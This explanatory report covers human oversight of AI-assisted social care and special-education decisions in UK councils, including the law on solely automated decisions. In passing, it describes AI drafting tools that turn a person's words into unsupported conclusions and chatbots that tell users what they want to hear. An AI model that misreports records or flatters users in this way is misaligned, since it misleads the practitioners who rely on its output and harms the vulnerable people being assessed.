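# Human oversight of AI-assisted decisions in UK council social care and education

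## How councils make care and education decisions, and where AI enters

Councils in England, Scotland and Wales decide who gets publicly funded social care, which children need help or protection, and what extra support a pupil with special educational needs must receive. Their staff now do part of this work with artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that writes up a home visit, drafts an assessment, answers a colleague's question or estimates how likely an older person is to fall. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after using such output.

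Official guidance and councils' own manuals allow AI tools to support, but not replace, professional judgement, which is a qualified practitioner's reasoned conclusion about a particular person. The Department for Education and the health department jointly published the latest national guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, on 20 November 2026. It covers both children's and adults' services and is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties. How much the limit on replacing judgement protects people depends on when in a case the council uses the tools and who reads their output before the council acts.

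### Three decisions and the people who take them

The Children Act 1989 sets two thresholds. Under section 17, a child is "in need" if the child is disabled, or is unlikely to reach or keep a reasonable level of health or development without services. Section 47 applies when the council has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The council must then make enquiries and decide whether to act.

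Under the statutory guidance for England, *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026), a supervisor or manager with a social work qualification should decide within one working day of a referral what kind of response the child needs. A lead practitioner then visits the family, sees the child (alone where possible) and collects information from teachers, health staff and others. The assessment should finish within 45 working days of the referral. The lead practitioner for a child in need does not have to be a social worker. If they are not and the case moves on to section 47 enquiries, a manager or supervisor who is a social worker should take charge of the enquiries, though only a court can make a care order. Councils can set stricter rules. Under Wokingham Children's Services' *Assessment process*, a qualified social worker should lead the assessment and a qualified manager should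 supervise. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 adds a duty to set up multi-agency child protection teams in every council area, as the Department for Education's *Improving help and child protection* (2026) explains.

Under the Care Act 2014, the main law on adult social care, a council must assess any adult who appears to need care and support, regardless of their income or how slight the need looks. To be eligible for support, the adult must meet three conditions: their needs arise from a physical or mental impairment or illness; those needs leave them unable to achieve two or more of the outcomes on a fixed list, which includes managing nutrition, washing and using the home safely; and the effect on their wellbeing is, or is likely to be, significant. A social worker, occupational therapist or other trained member of staff gathers the evidence and makes a recommendation. A team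 manager usually signs it off, but expensive care packages often go to a senior manager or a funding panel.

The third decision concerns the education, health and care plan (EHC plan), the legal document that sets out the support a child or young person with special educational needs must receive. Under the Children and Families Act 2014, the council decides first whether to assess the child and then whether the child needs a plan. It takes advice from the parents, the school, an educational psychologist, and health and care staff. A case officer drafts the plan, and an officer with delegated authority makes the council's decision, often after a panel has discussed the case.

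All three statutes make the local authority responsible for the decision, and it acts through its officers. The officer who signs has often never met the family and works from a document that a colleague wrote. An AI tool that influences what the colleague writes can therefore influence the decision, even if the signing officer never uses it.

Scotland's main equivalents are the Children (Scotland) Act 1995, the Social Work (Scotland) Act 1968 and the Education (Additional Support for Learning) (Scotland) Act 2004. Wales has the Social Services and Well-being (Wales) Act 2014 and the Additional Learning Needs and Education Tribunal (Wales) Act 2018. In Northern Ireland, health and social care trusts and the Education Authority take these decisions instead of councils, chiefly under the Children (Northern Ireland) Order 1995, the Health and Personal Social Services (Northern Ireland) Order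 1972 and the Education (Northern Ireland) Order 1996.

Several regulators have a hand in the work:

- The Information Commission, which took over from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 30 September 2026, enforces data protection law across the UK.
- The Care Quality Commission inspects care providers in England and assesses how councils carry out their adult care duties.
- Ofsted inspects children's services in England and, with the Care Quality Commission, local provision for special educational needs.
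- Social Work England registers social workers and can remove them from the register.
- The Health and Care Professions Council does the same UK-wide for occupational therapists and practitioner psychologists.
- Ofqual regulates exams and qualifications in England.
- The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces equality law in England, Scotland and Wales.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own care inspectorates and their own registers of social workers.

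### One adult's case, from phone call to care plan

Pressure on adult services explains much of the interest in AI. ADASS (2026), the association of England's directors of adult social services, estimated that more than 400,000 people were waiting for an assessment, for care or a direct payment to start, or for a review of their plan. It scaled up this estimate from returns by 136 of the 153 English councils with social care duties. The same councils overspent their adult care budgets by £715 million in 2025/26 and plan to save £909 million in 2026/27.

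Suppose an 82-year-old woman called Margaret lives alone and has twice left the oven on overnight. Her daughter rings the council, and an adviser takes the details. Software may already be used at this stage to transcribe the call and summarise it for the team that will take on the case.

Margaret then waits. If the council runs a predictive model, it may hold a risk score for her, which is a number or band that estimates how likely some outcome is. Staff may use the score to decide whom to see first. Peterborough City Council has models for falls and frailty, according to its head of service improvement (Hornsby, 2025, *Peterborough City Council’s digital transformation journey*).

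Before the visit, a social worker reads Margaret's file. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) lists searching complex case histories and identifying gaps in support among the jobs that AI can speed up. But if a search returns six notes out of sixty, the worker will probably read only those six.

At the visit, a transcription tool may record the conversation, turn it into text and draft an assessment under the council's headings. The social worker must check the draft, because these tools make errors as well as saving time. The tool can also turn what someone said into a conclusion. If Margaret remarks that she doesn't bother much with dinner, the transcript records her words, but a summary might say "poor appetite". A draft assessment might say "unable to manage nutrition", which is one of the listed outcomes in the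 eligibility test, although no one at the visit said that. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence, gathered views from suppliers, sector bodies and a session attended by 54 people from councils and adult care. Participants distinguished transcription from this kind of inference, and worried that inference could steer a practitioner who remains formally responsible. The briefing is not formal research, but its contributors work with the tools.

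The social worker now applies the three conditions and recommends that Margaret is eligible. She may ask a staff advice chatbot what equipment might help. To work out what the support should cost, many councils convert answers on the assessment form into points, and the points into an indicative budget. That calculation often uses simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it raises the same difficulty as a risk score because a figure appears on the screen before anyone has judged what the sum should be.

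The last step is the care and support plan, which a language model may also draft. In its advice to care providers, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care accepts that there is limited evidence of generative AI producing truly personalised plans, and tells providers that a member of staff must review any plan written with it. Margaret's manager approves the plan and the budget, and the council gives her a copy.

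A council's list of approved software may not cover all of these points. Lacey's contributors broadly agreed that staff also use AI informally, which they called shadow use. A manager who signs Margaret's assessment may not know that a language model wrote half of it.

### How the tools produce words and scores

A large language model is a program trained on a vast quantity of text to predict what comes next. To draft an assessment, the model receives the transcript and instructions about headings and style. It computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The transcript strongly affects these probabilities, so the draft normally follows the conversation. But no separate step checks the finished sentence against what Margaret said, so the draft can include a fluent statement that the transcript does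 not support, usually called a hallucination.

Transcription tools use two kinds of model in sequence. Newcastle City Council has published a description of Magic Notes, a tool that the company Beam supplies to social care teams. A speech recognition model from Deepgram, with OpenAI's Whisper as a fallback, turns the recording into text, and an OpenAI language model then writes the summary. The council states that none of these models makes decisions. If the speech recognition model transcribes something incorrectly, the language model has only the incorrect text to work from.

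A predictive model is built from past cases whose outcomes the council already knows. Suppose a council has records of several thousand older residents and of who later had a fall. Software looks for the weights that best predict those falls from the facts on file. In a simple model with invented weights, everyone starts at −3, a fall in the past year adds 1.2, and being over 80 adds 0.8. A person with both has a total, *s*, of −1. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) converts the total into a probability, here about 27 per cent. Someone with neither gets about 5 per cent. The council may then set cut-offs, for example labelling anyone above 20 per cent "high risk". Commercial models use many more facts and more complicated formulas, but the principle is the same.

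If the model fits well, 27 per cent means that about 27 in every 100 people with the same entries on file as Margaret had a fall. A rail on her stairs would not change the figure unless the database had a field for it. Falls are counted only if staff recorded them, so someone whose fall went unreported is counted as not having fallen.

Drafted text is easier to check than a percentage. Margaret's social worker can compare a drafted sentence with her own memory of the visit, but she has nothing similar to compare the 27 per cent figure with.

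### How many councils use AI

The Local Government Association, which represents councils, surveyed English authorities between December 2024 and February 2025 for its *State of the sector* (2025). Of those that replied, 95 per cent were using or exploring AI, though half said they were at the beginning of the process. Generative AI, which produces text or images, was far more common (83 per cent) than predictive AI (20 per cent). Among the councils using or exploring AI, 44 per cent had applied it in adult social care and 31 per cent in children's social care.

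Only a third of councils answered the survey, and the association warns against treating the results as representative. Councils keen on AI may well have been more likely to respond, and the fieldwork is nearly two years old. Even so, the gap between generative and predictive tools is wide enough that the typical AI-assisted decision in a council probably involves drafted text rather than a score.

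More recent evidence supports this. The Christian charity CARE reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care. Twenty-two councils, some of which may be among those 85, took part in a pilot of Minute, the government's note-taking tool, according to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*. The LPIP Hub's *AI in Local Government*, which analyses 101 published case studies, finds particularly strong use in note-taking, transcription, drafting and translation, along with chatbots for staff and the public. Published case studies tend to describe successes, so they show what councils try more reliably than how often it works. *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils* (Eichler, 2026) describes a study led by Heriot-Watt University of 208 councils in all four nations, some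 of them advancing quickly and many still in the earliest stages of digital development.

### Hey Geraldine, an assistant that advises staff

The advice chatbot in Margaret's case has a real counterpart at Peterborough City Council. Geraldine Jinks, a therapy practitioner in adult social care, had worked there for 35 years, and colleagues kept asking her the same questions about sensors, alarms and other equipment that helps people stay at home. According to Public Sector Executive's *Council turns long-standing staff member into a Chatbot to support social workers* (2024), the council brought in two outside firms in 2023, using government money meant to speed up hospital discharges, and Jinks spent three months supplying the chatbot with information. According to the government's entry on the tool, reprinted in Apolitical's *Hey Geraldine*, ready-made commercial systems had raised concerns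 about data privacy and did not reflect local circumstances.

Staff can type a question in ordinary language at any hour. In the council's own example, a practitioner has a client who forgets to turn the oven off. The assistant replies with links and options, such as a locking cooker valve or a possible check by the fire service. Hornsby reports that by December 2025 it drew on more than 500 pages of material. Jinks told the council that some colleagues thought they were chatting with her in person, which she put down to having written all the answers. The BBC's *Council turns experienced worker into AI chatbot* also includes this remark. Workers who believe that a trusted expert has replied have less reason to question the reply.

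There is little evidence of benefit. The assistant handled 1,200 conversations during a six-week trial, and the council estimated that each one saved 15 minutes, or about 300 hours in total. When the Department of Health and Social Care promoted the tool in November 2026, it repeated both figures without mentioning the trial and described Jinks as an occupational therapist, a title the law reserves for registered professionals. The figures are the council's own, date from 2024 or earlier, and measure time rather than how often the advice suited the person it was for.

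Hey Geraldine makes no decisions about Margaret, but it replaces a conversation between colleagues, which is a bigger change than it may seem. ai@cam's *What does it take for local government to use AI well?* (2026), drawing on a Cambridge University workshop with council staff, notes that councils' work can depend on unwritten knowledge and exchanges between colleagues. The assistant contains the part of Jinks's knowledge that she could write down. In a conversation with a colleague, she could also ask whether the cooker was gas or electric, and whether Margaret still wanted to cook.

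## What professional judgement is, and why it is reserved to people

A professional judgement is the reasoned conclusion that a practitioner draws from evidence, observation, law and experience. A colleague who asks whether Margaret still wants to cook is gathering material for one. *Using intuition in social work decision making* (Sicora, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a longer definition by co-author Brian Taylor of Ulster University, who describes judgement as an individual's "considered evaluation of evidence", which leads to an opinion and rests on values and knowledge as well as information. He defines a decision as a conscious choice between two or more courses of action, which several people can make together. So the social worker judges that Margaret cannot safely use her kitchen, and a manager or a panel decides what the council will do about it. Software could therefore replace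 the social worker's judgement even if the manager still made the decision.

### Procedures, predictions and records

Some council work needs almost no judgement. Worcestershire County Council uses AI to help process bus pass applications (Lepone, 2026, *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications*). An older person's pass depends on age and address, so two clerks with the same papers should give the same answer. The eligibility test for adult care is also a list of conditions, but the last is that the effect on the person's wellbeing is significant, which someone has to judge because no form can settle it.

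The government commissioned Eileen Munro, a professor at the London School of Economics, to review child protection in England, partly to find out how far procedures had crowded out judgement. In *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2011), she valued procedures because they let people from different agencies predict what each other will do and give novices simple rules to start from. But no procedure covers every family, and a worker can follow one correctly and still do the job badly. Adding procedures for unusual cases makes the manual too long to use. The inquiry into the death of Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old killed in London in 2000, for example, found 13 separate policy and guidance documents for staff. Munro wanted fewer rules, more expertise and no nationally fixed timescales for assessments, but the 2026 statutory guidance still has a 45-day limit.

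A judgement needs both a prediction, which is an estimate of what will happen, and a view of what matters. Under principles that Munro adapted from the police, anyone making a decision about risk should weigh the value and likelihood of the benefits against the seriousness and likelihood of the harms. Margaret's 27 per cent chance of a fall is only one of these four quantities, the likelihood of harm. A stair rail might be worth fitting even if that chance were 5 per cent, because it costs little and takes nothing away from her. Moving her into a care home might be wrong even at 60 per cent if she would rather live with the risk. Under the same principles, a manager should assess the social worker's decision by the quality of the reasoning, not by whether Margaret later fell.

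The written record is harder to separate from judgement. Munro thought good records important, since a child may one day rely on them, but she observed that little of a social worker's thinking ever reaches the file. On that view, software could take over the writing without affecting the thinking. Speakers at a webinar run by CELCIS, a children's care centre at the University of Strathclyde, were less sure. In the transcript, *Is AI your new critical friend in social work practice?* (2026), Beth Weaver of Strathclyde cited the social work academic Paul Michael Garrett, who holds that practitioners make sense of a case partly by writing it up. If Garrett is right, a worker who relies on even a perfectly accurate draft may miss a chance to think about the case. Nobody has measured how much this matters, and Weaver called the effect of these tools on practitioners' critical thinking "really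 understudied".

Practitioners also form much of a judgement before they can put it into words. An experienced worker may sense a child's fear within minutes of entering a house. The psychologist Herbert Simon, whom Sicora and colleagues quote, explained such intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory. Munro accepted that intuition is valuable but prone to predictable errors. It makes people feel certain, and parents told her review that workers had often made up their minds before a meeting began. Her remedy was for practitioners to spell out the evidence behind the feeling and let a supervisor or colleague challenge it. The definition includes the word "reasoned" because a hunch that nobody can examine is not yet a professional judgement.

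### Three readings of the principle

People who agree that AI should not replace professional judgement may be agreeing to different things. On the narrowest reading, AI may not take the final decision. A stricter one also stops AI from recommending what the decision should be. The strictest stops it from shaping the evidence on which the person decides. The differences are large once the readings meet actual tools:

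| Use of software in Margaret's case | AI may not decide | AI may not recommend | AI may not shape the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses support with no person involved | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Drafts a finding that she is eligible | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Flags a gap in her support | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Summarises the home visit | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Picks six notes out of sixty for the worker to read | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

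Councils tend to promise the first of these. *AI trial could reduce care waiting times for vulnerable children* (Lepone, 2025) reports that when Somerset Council announced a trial of AI in writing EHC plans, its spokesperson said a human being would always be involved. Someone who only corrected the spelling would satisfy that promise. Radio Exe's *Jobs will not be cut*, about Plymouth, contains a firmer assurance that people will take the sensitive or important decisions, although AI could do 80 per cent of the work of a "first-cut". How much this leaves to the professional depends on which tasks are in the 80 per cent.

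A roundtable of sector leaders, academics and people with experience of using services took a stricter position at an AI summit in Birmingham in May 2026, held by the regulator Social Work England and Skills for Care, the workforce body for adult care. According to Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026), they said that AI should not play "any role in making decisions about someone's care", and that this should be explicit in regulation. Taken literally, this could rule out even an AI-written summary that the decision-maker reads. But the same people wanted AI to reduce administrative work, and much of that work in social care involves writing documents that other people use to make decisions, so the statement makes most sense as a bar on AI recommendations.

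Six months later ministers announced guidance that welcomes tools for tasks including identifying gaps in support. Identifying a gap means judging that Margaret needs something she is not getting, so such output is effectively a recommendation. Josh MacAlister, the children's minister, said in the Department of Health and Social Care announcement that no technology could replace the knowledge and skill of a brilliant social worker. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, wanted professional judgement to stay central. Both remarks fit the narrow reading but do not fit a ban on recommendations very well. Sarah McClinton, the chief social worker for adults, attended the roundtable in May and welcomed the guidance in November. She may have disagreed with the roundtable, whose published account does not attribute views to individuals, or she may regard a flagged gap as information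 for the decision rather than part of it.

The distinction matters most for people the software misses. *Hertfordshire social care officials using AI to identify carers* (Price, 2025) describes an AI tool that Hertfordshire County Council uses to find unpaid carers who may be close to crisis, based on risk factors in anonymised case notes. A worker can look again at a carer the tool has flagged. But if the tool misses a carer and nobody else notices, the council makes no decision about them, so a promise that a human will make the final decision does not protect them.

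The worry behind the strictest reading is sound, but few councils could accept that reading because it would end AI summaries and searches. Sarah Blackmore, a director at Social Work England, is confident that AI cannot replace the relationships on which social work depends. She worries about social workers who welcome its help with reports and visit notes, then let its use spread into practice itself (Blackmore, 2026). This happened with Margaret's remark about dinner, which became "poor appetite" and then an inability to manage nutrition. A workable compromise would let software shape the evidence only where someone who was present can check the result against the source.

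### The case for reserving judgement to people

One argument for the principle is that the data leave things out. Munro argued that families differ too much for any procedure to cover them, and the same is true of the fields in a database. In one method she recommended, a social worker and a child draw three houses, for good things, worries and dreams, and the child fills them in. A form with a box for "child's views" would hold very little of the result. This argument has lost some force since 2011, because a language model can read a whole transcript, not just the boxes on a form. But neither a model nor a human reader of the file has access to what nobody said or wrote down, so the argument favours the worker who made the visit more than people in general.

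A related argument is that the worker's relationship with a family is itself a source of evidence. Before there is anything to record, a worker has to get through the front door and ask about violence or drinking in a way that a parent is willing to answer. Munro thought these skills just as useful as knowing what data to collect, and also wanted workers to learn to sense when a child or parent is being evasive. Supporters of transcription tools accept this and say that a worker who isn't taking notes can listen better. That is plausible, but a figure in the government's November announcement suggests otherwise. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that an AI tool piloted in Swindon cut the average assessment conversation from an hour and a half to half an hour, and presents the change as a success. Workers may have spent much of the missing hour typing, but if they didn't, the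 council saved time by collecting less evidence.

Someone must also be accountable for the decision, which means a person or body must be able to explain it and put it right. A social worker who signs a draft without understanding where it came from can do neither. A regulator can strike a social worker off the register, and no comparable sanction exists for a language model. David Gaylard, a social work lecturer quoted in a digital skills resource from the Northern Ireland Social Care Council, asks what the point of becoming a registered professional would be if prompts and algorithms could settle complex matters. These points only partly support reserving judgement to people, because a council could run a fully automated system and accept legal responsibility for every result. Group decisions also blur responsibility. Sicora and colleagues note that deciding together shields individuals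 from punishment and regret.

The remaining argument concerns the person the decision is about. Margaret may want to explain that she skips dinner because her daughter brings a hot lunch, and whoever decides must be able to consider that and change their mind. A chatbot can revise its text when someone objects, but it may do so without weighing the objection, because, as Weaver pointed out, these systems tend to tell users what they want to hear. The roundtable participants feared that AI would widen the imbalance of power between social workers and the people they support if it misrepresented those people. Caroline Webb of the University of Birmingham told the CELCIS audience that people who use services want other people, not machines, to decide about their lives. She based this on conversations, and she and her colleague Tarsem Singh Cooner acknowledged that there is hardly any research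 on what service users think about AI.

These arguments are good reasons to keep the final decision with a person, ideally one who has met the family or talked to someone who has. They do not show that the person should decide without statistical help, and there is strong evidence against unaided human judgement where a decision depends on a forecast.

### The evidence that statistical rules predict better

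In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at forecasting outcomes such as success in training and reoffending after release from prison. In all but one, the rule did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 such studies and found the rules about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The rules were clearly better in between a third and a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts in between 6 and 16 per cent. The rules were still more accurate when the experts were experienced. The experts did relatively worse when they had interview material, which weakens the case for relying on the relationship as evidence.

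People assessing the same child protection case can reach different conclusions. In *Risk Assessment in Child Protective Services* (1999), Christopher Baird and colleagues had several people rate the risk in the same American case files, using either a statistical scoring tool or one of two tools built on expert consensus. Raters using the statistical tool agreed with each other far more often, though nowhere near perfectly. In *Decision Making in Child Protection* (2015), Rami Benbenishty and colleagues gave one written case of suspected maltreatment to 828 practitioners in Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Northern Ireland. The practitioners' general attitudes to child welfare, including how they felt about removing children from home, were associated with how much risk they saw and what they recommended. The researchers also varied whether the mother wanted her child removed, but this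 made no difference to the answers.

These findings undermine one of Munro's safeguards, the principle that a risk decision should be consistent with what similar professionals would have decided in the same circumstances. If similar professionals disagree widely, almost any decision meets that test. Experience does not reliably improve judgement either. Munro says, as do Sicora and colleagues, that intuition improves only with prompt and accurate feedback, which child protection workers rarely get. For example, a worker who recommends taking a child into care never finds out what would have happened at home.

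Meehl himself gave a famous defence of human judgement. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula. Margaret's file may contain similar exceptions, which a person can spot. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl later argued, in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), that experts who are free to overrule a formula see too many exceptions and lose accuracy overall. Letting people overrule a formula therefore helps only if they do so rarely and for reasons they can state.

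A better reply is that most of the research tests forecasts, and much of what councils decide is not a forecast. Later events can show whether Margaret fell, but not whether the effect on her wellbeing was "significant" in the sense of the Care Act, or whether she was right to prefer her own kitchen to a safer room elsewhere. This reply is weaker where a legal test includes a prediction. The test in section 47 of the Children Act includes whether a child is likely to suffer significant harm, and a well-tested rule may well predict that more accurately than the social worker. The testing matters because a rule can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong every time.

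Most of the AI that councils use also differs from the statistical rules that Meehl's successors tested. Those rules took their weights from known outcomes, and researchers then checked the forecasts against what happened. A language model that drafts "unable to manage nutrition" has not normally been tested against what later happened to people like Margaret. The 70 years of research on statistical prediction therefore does not justify letting such a model recommend who is eligible. It supports the narrower conclusion that where a decision contains a forecast and a council has a properly validated tool for it, the practitioner should see the result and give a reason for departing from it. A complete ban on recommendations would lose that benefit. The roundtable's position is easier to defend for drafted findings about need, where nobody has shown that the software does better than the person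 who made the visit.

### Twenty-two posts in Worcestershire

Councils often reassure staff that AI will not replace them, but this does not promise that AI will not replace their judgement. Worcestershire County Council illustrates the difference. Eichler (2026), drawing on the BBC, reports in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* that in November 2026 the council was consulting on removing 22 full-time equivalent posts in children's and adult social care, with AI taking on administrative work. Social workers would use Beam Notes, which turns meetings into structured reports and could free 20 to 30 per cent of their time. The council faces a £98 million budget gap next year and plans to cut the equivalent of about 100 jobs in all. The union Unison called the posts "critical to safeguarding". The deputy leader, Adam Kent, said that AI was a way to transform services,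 not to remove staff.

The plan complies with even the strictest reading's ban on AI decisions or recommendations, provided that Beam Notes only writes up what people said. Its summaries would shape the evidence whether or not the council cut any posts. Eichler does not identify the 22 jobs. If they are administrative, qualified staff will go on making every judgement they make now. At an earlier CELCIS webinar, a speaker called social work perhaps the safest job around, because it combines human relationships with decisions based on values. That could be true even if people who work alongside social workers lose their jobs.

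The plan could still weaken judgement by taking away the time it needs. If the 22 people do work that social workers would otherwise have to do, between 73 and 110 full-time social workers would each have to save the promised 20 to 30 per cent of their time to make up for the hours lost. The saved hours would then go on the administrators' former tasks or on work that the software now does, not on families. The council's AI strategy (Worcestershire County Council, 2026), published before this consultation, expects automation both to reduce costs and to free staff for "person-centred activities", but the same saved hour cannot do both.

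The estimate of time saved may also be too high. Someone has to check each draft, as Weaver told the CELCIS audience, and Cooner warned that suppliers persuade councils with six-week trials that reveal little about the longer term. Administrators may also notice when a family has cancelled three visits in a row, which a transcription tool would miss because it only records meetings that take place.

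Plymouth has described similar technology without the job cuts. Sue Dann, a Plymouth cabinet member, told Radio Exe that demand for care was rising faster than budgets and that the council wanted to free staff for more complex work. The figures to watch in Worcestershire are the number of families per social worker and the length and frequency of visits. If the council cuts the posts and the software saves less than hoped, social workers will have less time to ask Margaret about the hot lunch, even though one of them will still sign her assessment.

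## Solely automated decisions and meaningful human involvement in data protection law

Under the UK GDPR, the UK's main law on personal data, a decision is solely automated if nobody had a meaningful part in taking it, and extra rules apply when such a decision has serious effects. A social worker's signature on Margaret's assessment does not prove that a person took the decision in this sense. The rules are the same in all four nations. *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that they bind the organisation that uses the software, which stays responsible even if it bought the tool from a supplier.

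On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The old Article banned solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the decision was necessary for a contract, a law required or authorised it, or the person consented. The government's Explanatory Notes to the Act say that similar conditions now apply only to decisions that use special category data, which has extra legal protection and includes data on health, ethnicity and religion. An organisation can leave other decisions to software if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and provides four safeguards.

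The regulator summarises the change in the law as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change is not retroactive, so the old Article still governs a decision made in January 2026.

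To find out whether the new Articles apply, a council has to answer three questions:

1. Is the system making a decision about a person?
2. Is that decision significant?
3. Did a person have a meaningful part in taking it?

Articles 22B and 22C apply only if the answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), on automated decision-making, recommends considering the questions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision will probably look for human involvement in the wrong place.

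### Draft guidance and a code still to come

The Act does not define "meaningful". The fullest official reading is in draft guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator at the time, published on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The ICO had planned to finish the guidance in spring 2026, and by August lawyers expected it that summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Guidance on the old law stays available until the final version replaces it (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

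Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, which Arnold & Porter expects to take effect in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, and so will the regulator when it enforces the law. The draft guidance has no such status. The regulator was still gathering material for the code this autumn through a call for evidence on AI agents, which ran until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). For now, councils have only draft guidance on the most important phrase in a settled statute.

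### When software makes a significant decision

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the main chapter of the draft, defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what an organisation does or engage a person's rights. To make a decision, a system has to evaluate something about the person. A lettings platform's system makes one when it examines someone's rental history and behaviour and then blocks a lease. But if a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the business made the decision.

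Suppose Margaret's daughter had filled in an online form instead of ringing the council. The form asks about washing, meals, falls and health conditions, and has a box for anything else. Software scores the answers, then either sends the contact to the adult care team or closes it with a message linking to advice pages. The daughter writes that her mother has twice left the oven on overnight but "manages fine otherwise", and the software closes the contact.

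That is a decision, because the result depends on an evaluation of what the daughter wrote. If the form had only redirected people with a postcode in another council's area, it would have been applying a rule that staff had already set. Issuing an older person's bus pass is probably also just applying a rule. With a cut-off score, staff may have chosen the number, but the software works out whether each person is above or below it, so a council could not safely describe the outcome as just applying a rule.

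Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one. The ICO's examples of a legal effect include approving or refusing access to a public service or benefit. For similarly significant effects, it lists areas of life such as health, education, housing and essential services. Refusing a care package or an EHC plan clearly qualifies. Closing Margaret's online contact arguably does too, because the Care Act entitles her to an assessment if she appears to need care, and someone who reads that their contact is closed will probably take it as a refusal. A council might argue that it does not qualify, since Margaret's daughter can always try again.

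The same decision can affect some people more than others. When a council closes a contact, someone who wanted a leaflet is merely inconvenienced, but someone who leaves the oven on may be in danger. The ICO therefore says organisations should give everyone the safeguards unless they are confident they can identify who will be significantly affected. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, adds that decisions which disproportionately affect vulnerable groups are generally more likely to count as significant.

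Favourable decisions can also be significant, because Article 22A, unlike the parallel rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, is not limited to adverse effects. Decisions about whom to prioritise can be significant too. In one ICO example, hospital software sorts incoming patients by urgency, using their symptoms and medical history. The ICO treats this as solely automated if nobody is meaningfully involved. A council that let software rank its waiting list might be making the same kind of decision. The ICO thinks an AI summary of a meeting will usually fall outside the rules.

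### Five criteria for meaningful involvement

A decision can be solely automated even when a person is present. For councils, Article 22A requires "meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This is more demanding than the test the 2025 Act sets for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Under that test, giving an officer a "reject" button would be enough to stop a decision counting as entirely automated, even if she never considered pressing it.

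In its draft, the ICO gives five criteria, which it does not present as a complete list. It expects the reviewer to apply them to every decision about a person.

1. The reviewer assesses the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome. This means considering the case and not simply noting that the software has finished with it.
2. The reviewer is able to influence the outcome. A screen that offers only a "confirm" button would fail, and so, in all likelihood, would a workload that leaves no time to do anything else.
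3. The reviewer has discretion and authority to alter the decision. An officer who can agree with the software alone but needs a manager's permission to disagree has less authority than her job title suggests.
4. The reviewer has suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. An excellent social worker could fall short here if nobody had told her that the form's software copes badly with people who play down their problems.
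5. The reviewer takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision. For Margaret, that means reading the daughter's answers as well as the score.

The last criterion requires less than a good social worker would do. It covers the material on which the decision was based, so a reviewer could apparently meet it without ringing Margaret to find out what the form had missed. The draft says that a reviewer "should" meet the criteria but that the organisation "must" ensure the involvement is active and not a token gesture. Failing one criterion may therefore not automatically make a decision solely automated, but a council that failed two or three would have little evidence of meaningful involvement.

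The ICO illustrates the criteria with a lateness warning at work. A clocking-in system flags an employee, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue the warning. The manager's involvement is meaningful, but the case is easy because the manager can check whether the employee was late. An officer who sees that the software has rated Margaret's needs as low has no equivalent fact to check.

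Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health or behaviour. Under Article 22A, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act sets no level of profiling above which human involvement stops counting as meaningful. The ICO explains that profiling matters because profiles are often complex and reviewers find them difficult to explain or challenge. So the more a decision depends on a profile, the more a council should be able to show about what its reviewer did.

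The timing of human involvement matters as much as its quality. It must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person and while someone can still change it. With an online form, this means after the software produces its result and before the message goes to the family. Designing the system doesn't count, because the designers finished long before Margaret's case existed. Entering the data doesn't count either. If Margaret's daughter had rung and an adviser had typed her answers into the same form, the decision would still have been solely automated.

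Spot checks do not provide meaningful human involvement in the decisions they leave out. If the software closes 60 contacts a day and an officer examines six of them properly, the other 54 have had no human involvement. The six checks are worth doing because they may reveal a fault in the system, but they do not change the legal status of the other 54 decisions.

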